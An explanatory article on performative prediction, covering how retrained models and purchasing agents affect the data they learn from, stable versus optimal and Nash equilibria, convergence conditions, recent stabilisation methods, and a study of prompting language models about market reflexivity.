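Many companies retrain a model on recent data and redeploy it, rather than using agents that learn continuously. Research on performative prediction distinguishes two goals for such a model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss (the error or cost that the designer wants to minimise) on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every candidate model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

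The purchasing example can show the difference if one company makes all the estimates and sets them to the same value, *e*. The index *z* is then 10 + 0.8*e*. Let the loss be the squared forecast error plus a storage cost of 2 for each unit of the estimate:

(*z* − *e*)² + 2*e*

Retraining treats the latest *z* as fixed, so the best estimate is *z* − 1. At *e* = 45, retraining no longer changes the estimate, the index is 46 and the loss is 91. If the company instead allows for its effect on the index, the loss becomes (10 − 0.2*e*)² + 2*e*, which is lowest at *e* = 25, where the index is 30 and the loss is 75.

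Retraining would move the company away from the optimal estimate. With the index at 30, an estimate of 29 seems to reduce the loss from 75 to 59, so the company would raise its estimate. The index would then rise too, and further retraining would lead back to 45. Neither goal yields the outside demand of 10, so an operator who needs that figure still has to subtract the agents' influence.

Stability is easier to verify than optimality. An operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces, but can confirm that it is optimal only by comparing it with every other possible model, each judged on the data that it would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). But stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital model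 that predicts a patient will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment and the patient dies, the prediction looks accurate and retraining will not correct it.

A stable model may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A model that retrains on only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal prediction is one half, but it produces an outcome of 1, so retraining would change the prediction to 1.

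### Several retrained models

When several companies retrain models on data they all affect, the system is at a stable equilibrium if each model is the best one for the data that the models together produce. The counterpart of the optimum is a Nash equilibrium, in which each company accounts for its own effect on the data and takes the other companies' models as given. Suppose five companies each control one purchasing agent with the same loss as before.

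| What each agent allows for | Estimate | Index | Loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (stable equilibrium) | 45 | 46 | 91 |
| Its own influence (Nash equilibrium) | 44.0 | 45.2 | 89.5 |
| Everyone's influence (joint optimum) | 25 | 30 | 75 |

An agent gains little here by accounting for its own influence, just as subtracting that influence left most of the error earlier. The companies would have to coordinate to reach the joint optimum.

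#### When retraining settles

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable equilibrium. It uses a matrix of influences, in which each entry is a limit on how far one agent's best choice can move when another's model moves by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each round. If the radius is below 1, retraining converges. For the five purchasing agents, every entry is 0.16 and the radius is 0.8, but for seven agents the radius is 1.12.

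The matrix can show that a system is safe when a single combined measure cannot. Suppose five agents form a ring and each responds only to the agent before it, with a strength of 0.8. The radius is 0.8, so they converge. An earlier condition combined all the influences into one number, which is 1.79 here and does not guarantee convergence. Even when the radius is low, a disturbance can grow for several rounds before it fades.

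Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems above 1 in which no learning method can avoid losses that grow steadily for a time, even with access to every agent's observations. They don't show that all systems above 1 behave this way. Measuring the entries also requires separating influence from shared outside shocks, which is rarely possible from logs alone.

One proposal is to penalise each agent for moving away from a fixed reference. For example, the estimates of seven purchasing agents would otherwise grow without limit, even with damping. If the agents give the reading twice the weight of a fixed reference of 10, their estimates settle at 39.5. But the penalty changes where the agents settle, and 39.5 is still nearly four times outside demand.

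#### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, set the penalty automatically. After each round, their method measures how much the new data would change each player's preferred adjustment, relative to how far all the players have moved. It then makes the penalty large enough for the highest sensitivity seen so far. In a simulated ride-share market with two companies, total revenue was $228,348 with this method, compared with $207,515 for ordinary retraining and $212,102 for the best of five earlier methods. The method also earned the most in a simulation of 28 oil-exporting countries.

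In these simulations, the researchers started from real data but chose the formula for how the market responds. The players also have to share their sensitivities to set the penalty, which competitors may refuse to do. Higher revenue does not show that sellers understand demand better, as the example of the two sellers who left each other out of their models illustrates.

Farina and Perdomo need no limit on feedback because they use a mixture of models instead of one. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, choosing at random among all the models it has produced is approximately stable, however the world responds. In the example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, training on all past outcomes brings the predictions close to one half. The result extends to several players, but they would all have to use their models from the same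 randomly chosen round.

This can take many deployments, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that needs exponentially fewer. The number it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters and to the logarithm of the required precision, so each further decimal place requires about the same number of extra deployments.

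Operators may also want to know how precisely they have located an equilibrium. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals for both stable and Nash equilibria. For stable equilibria, the intervals account for sampling error from all earlier rounds of retraining. For Nash equilibria, the method first fits a model of how the data respond to the players. These intervals measure uncertainty about the equilibrium, not about outside demand. With enough data, the naive purchasing agents could have a very narrow interval around 50.

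### Telling a language model about the loop

With a language model, the simplest intervention is to explain the feedback in the prompt. Park tested this on the dot-com bubble (1996–2001) and the global financial crisis (2004–2009), with 72 monthly forecasts for each. Park gave the models an American share index with its dates removed and prices rescaled, so that they couldn't easily recall what had happened. Four prompts provided increasing amounts of information: prices alone, then company earnings, then an explanation of reflexivity, and finally an account of how it works at each stage of a boom and bust.

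The earlier comparison showed gains for some models and losses for others. The table pools Park's results for all three models and both lengths of price history, giving 432 forecasts per cell.

| Prompt | Correct direction, dot-com bubble | Correct direction, financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Prices and earnings | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| The same, with reflexivity explained | 52.1% | 58.1% |
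| The same, with each stage explained | 54.4% | 57.4% |

Explaining reflexivity in the prompt produced two more correct forecasts out of 864, and the fullest prompt produced eight more than prices alone. Even these small gains are uncertain because the 864 forecasts cover only 144 months, with six forecasts for each month. Park argues that the differences between models are meaningful rather than noise, although GPT-5's gain depended on the longer price history.

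Park also turned the forecasts into a strategy of holding shares or cash and measured its return relative to its volatility. With the fullest prompt, the strategy beat holding the index on this measure in only two of the six combinations of model and history.

The experiment may understate the value of an explanation, because even the simplest prompt described the stages of a boom and mentioned a self-reinforcing loop. The experiment also gave the models no information about their own part in the market, and Park leaves testing the effect of that information to future work. A general theory of feedback doesn't give an agent the numbers it needs to correct its estimate. A more useful prompt for a purchasing agent would state the feedback strength, the delay and its peers' last estimates. A designer could then check whether the agent's estimate moves from 50 towards 10.

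### Choosing a design by what the designer controls

A designer who controls only one agent has to estimate its peers' influence, while one who controls all the agents can have them share their estimates. Changing the environment can help even agents that remain naive. For example, if the index operator halves the weight of the agents' orders, the five purchasing agents settle at 16.7 instead of 50.

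| What the designer controls | What to do | What it requires | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that can't see its peers' actions | Treat its past actions as choices and subtract their effect. Estimate the peers' effect with a perturbation test, or from its own estimate if they are copies | Its own log, the feedback strength and the delay | Its estimate of outside demand rises when more agents join |
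| One agent that can see its peers' actions | Subtract everyone's effect from the signal, then weigh each peer's action once, as a report | The peers' actions and what each peer knew | Its predictions of the peers get worse as they learn |
| All agents | Share estimates so that each agent can subtract the whole feedback. Use difference rewards if the agents have a common goal, and damping if the feedback is negative | A common log and a model of the group's result | The estimate changes with the number of agents while outside demand does not |
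| All agents, as retrained models | Add a penalty for leaving an outside reference, or use a mixture of past models. Use data diversion when comparing versions | A record of which model produced which data | Retraining changes nothing, but an outside measurement disagrees with the model |
| The environment | Publish outside demand separately, as in a supply chain that shares customers' purchases, or reduce the agents' weight in the signal | A way to tell agents' actions from customers' | Undeclared agents appear in the data as customers |
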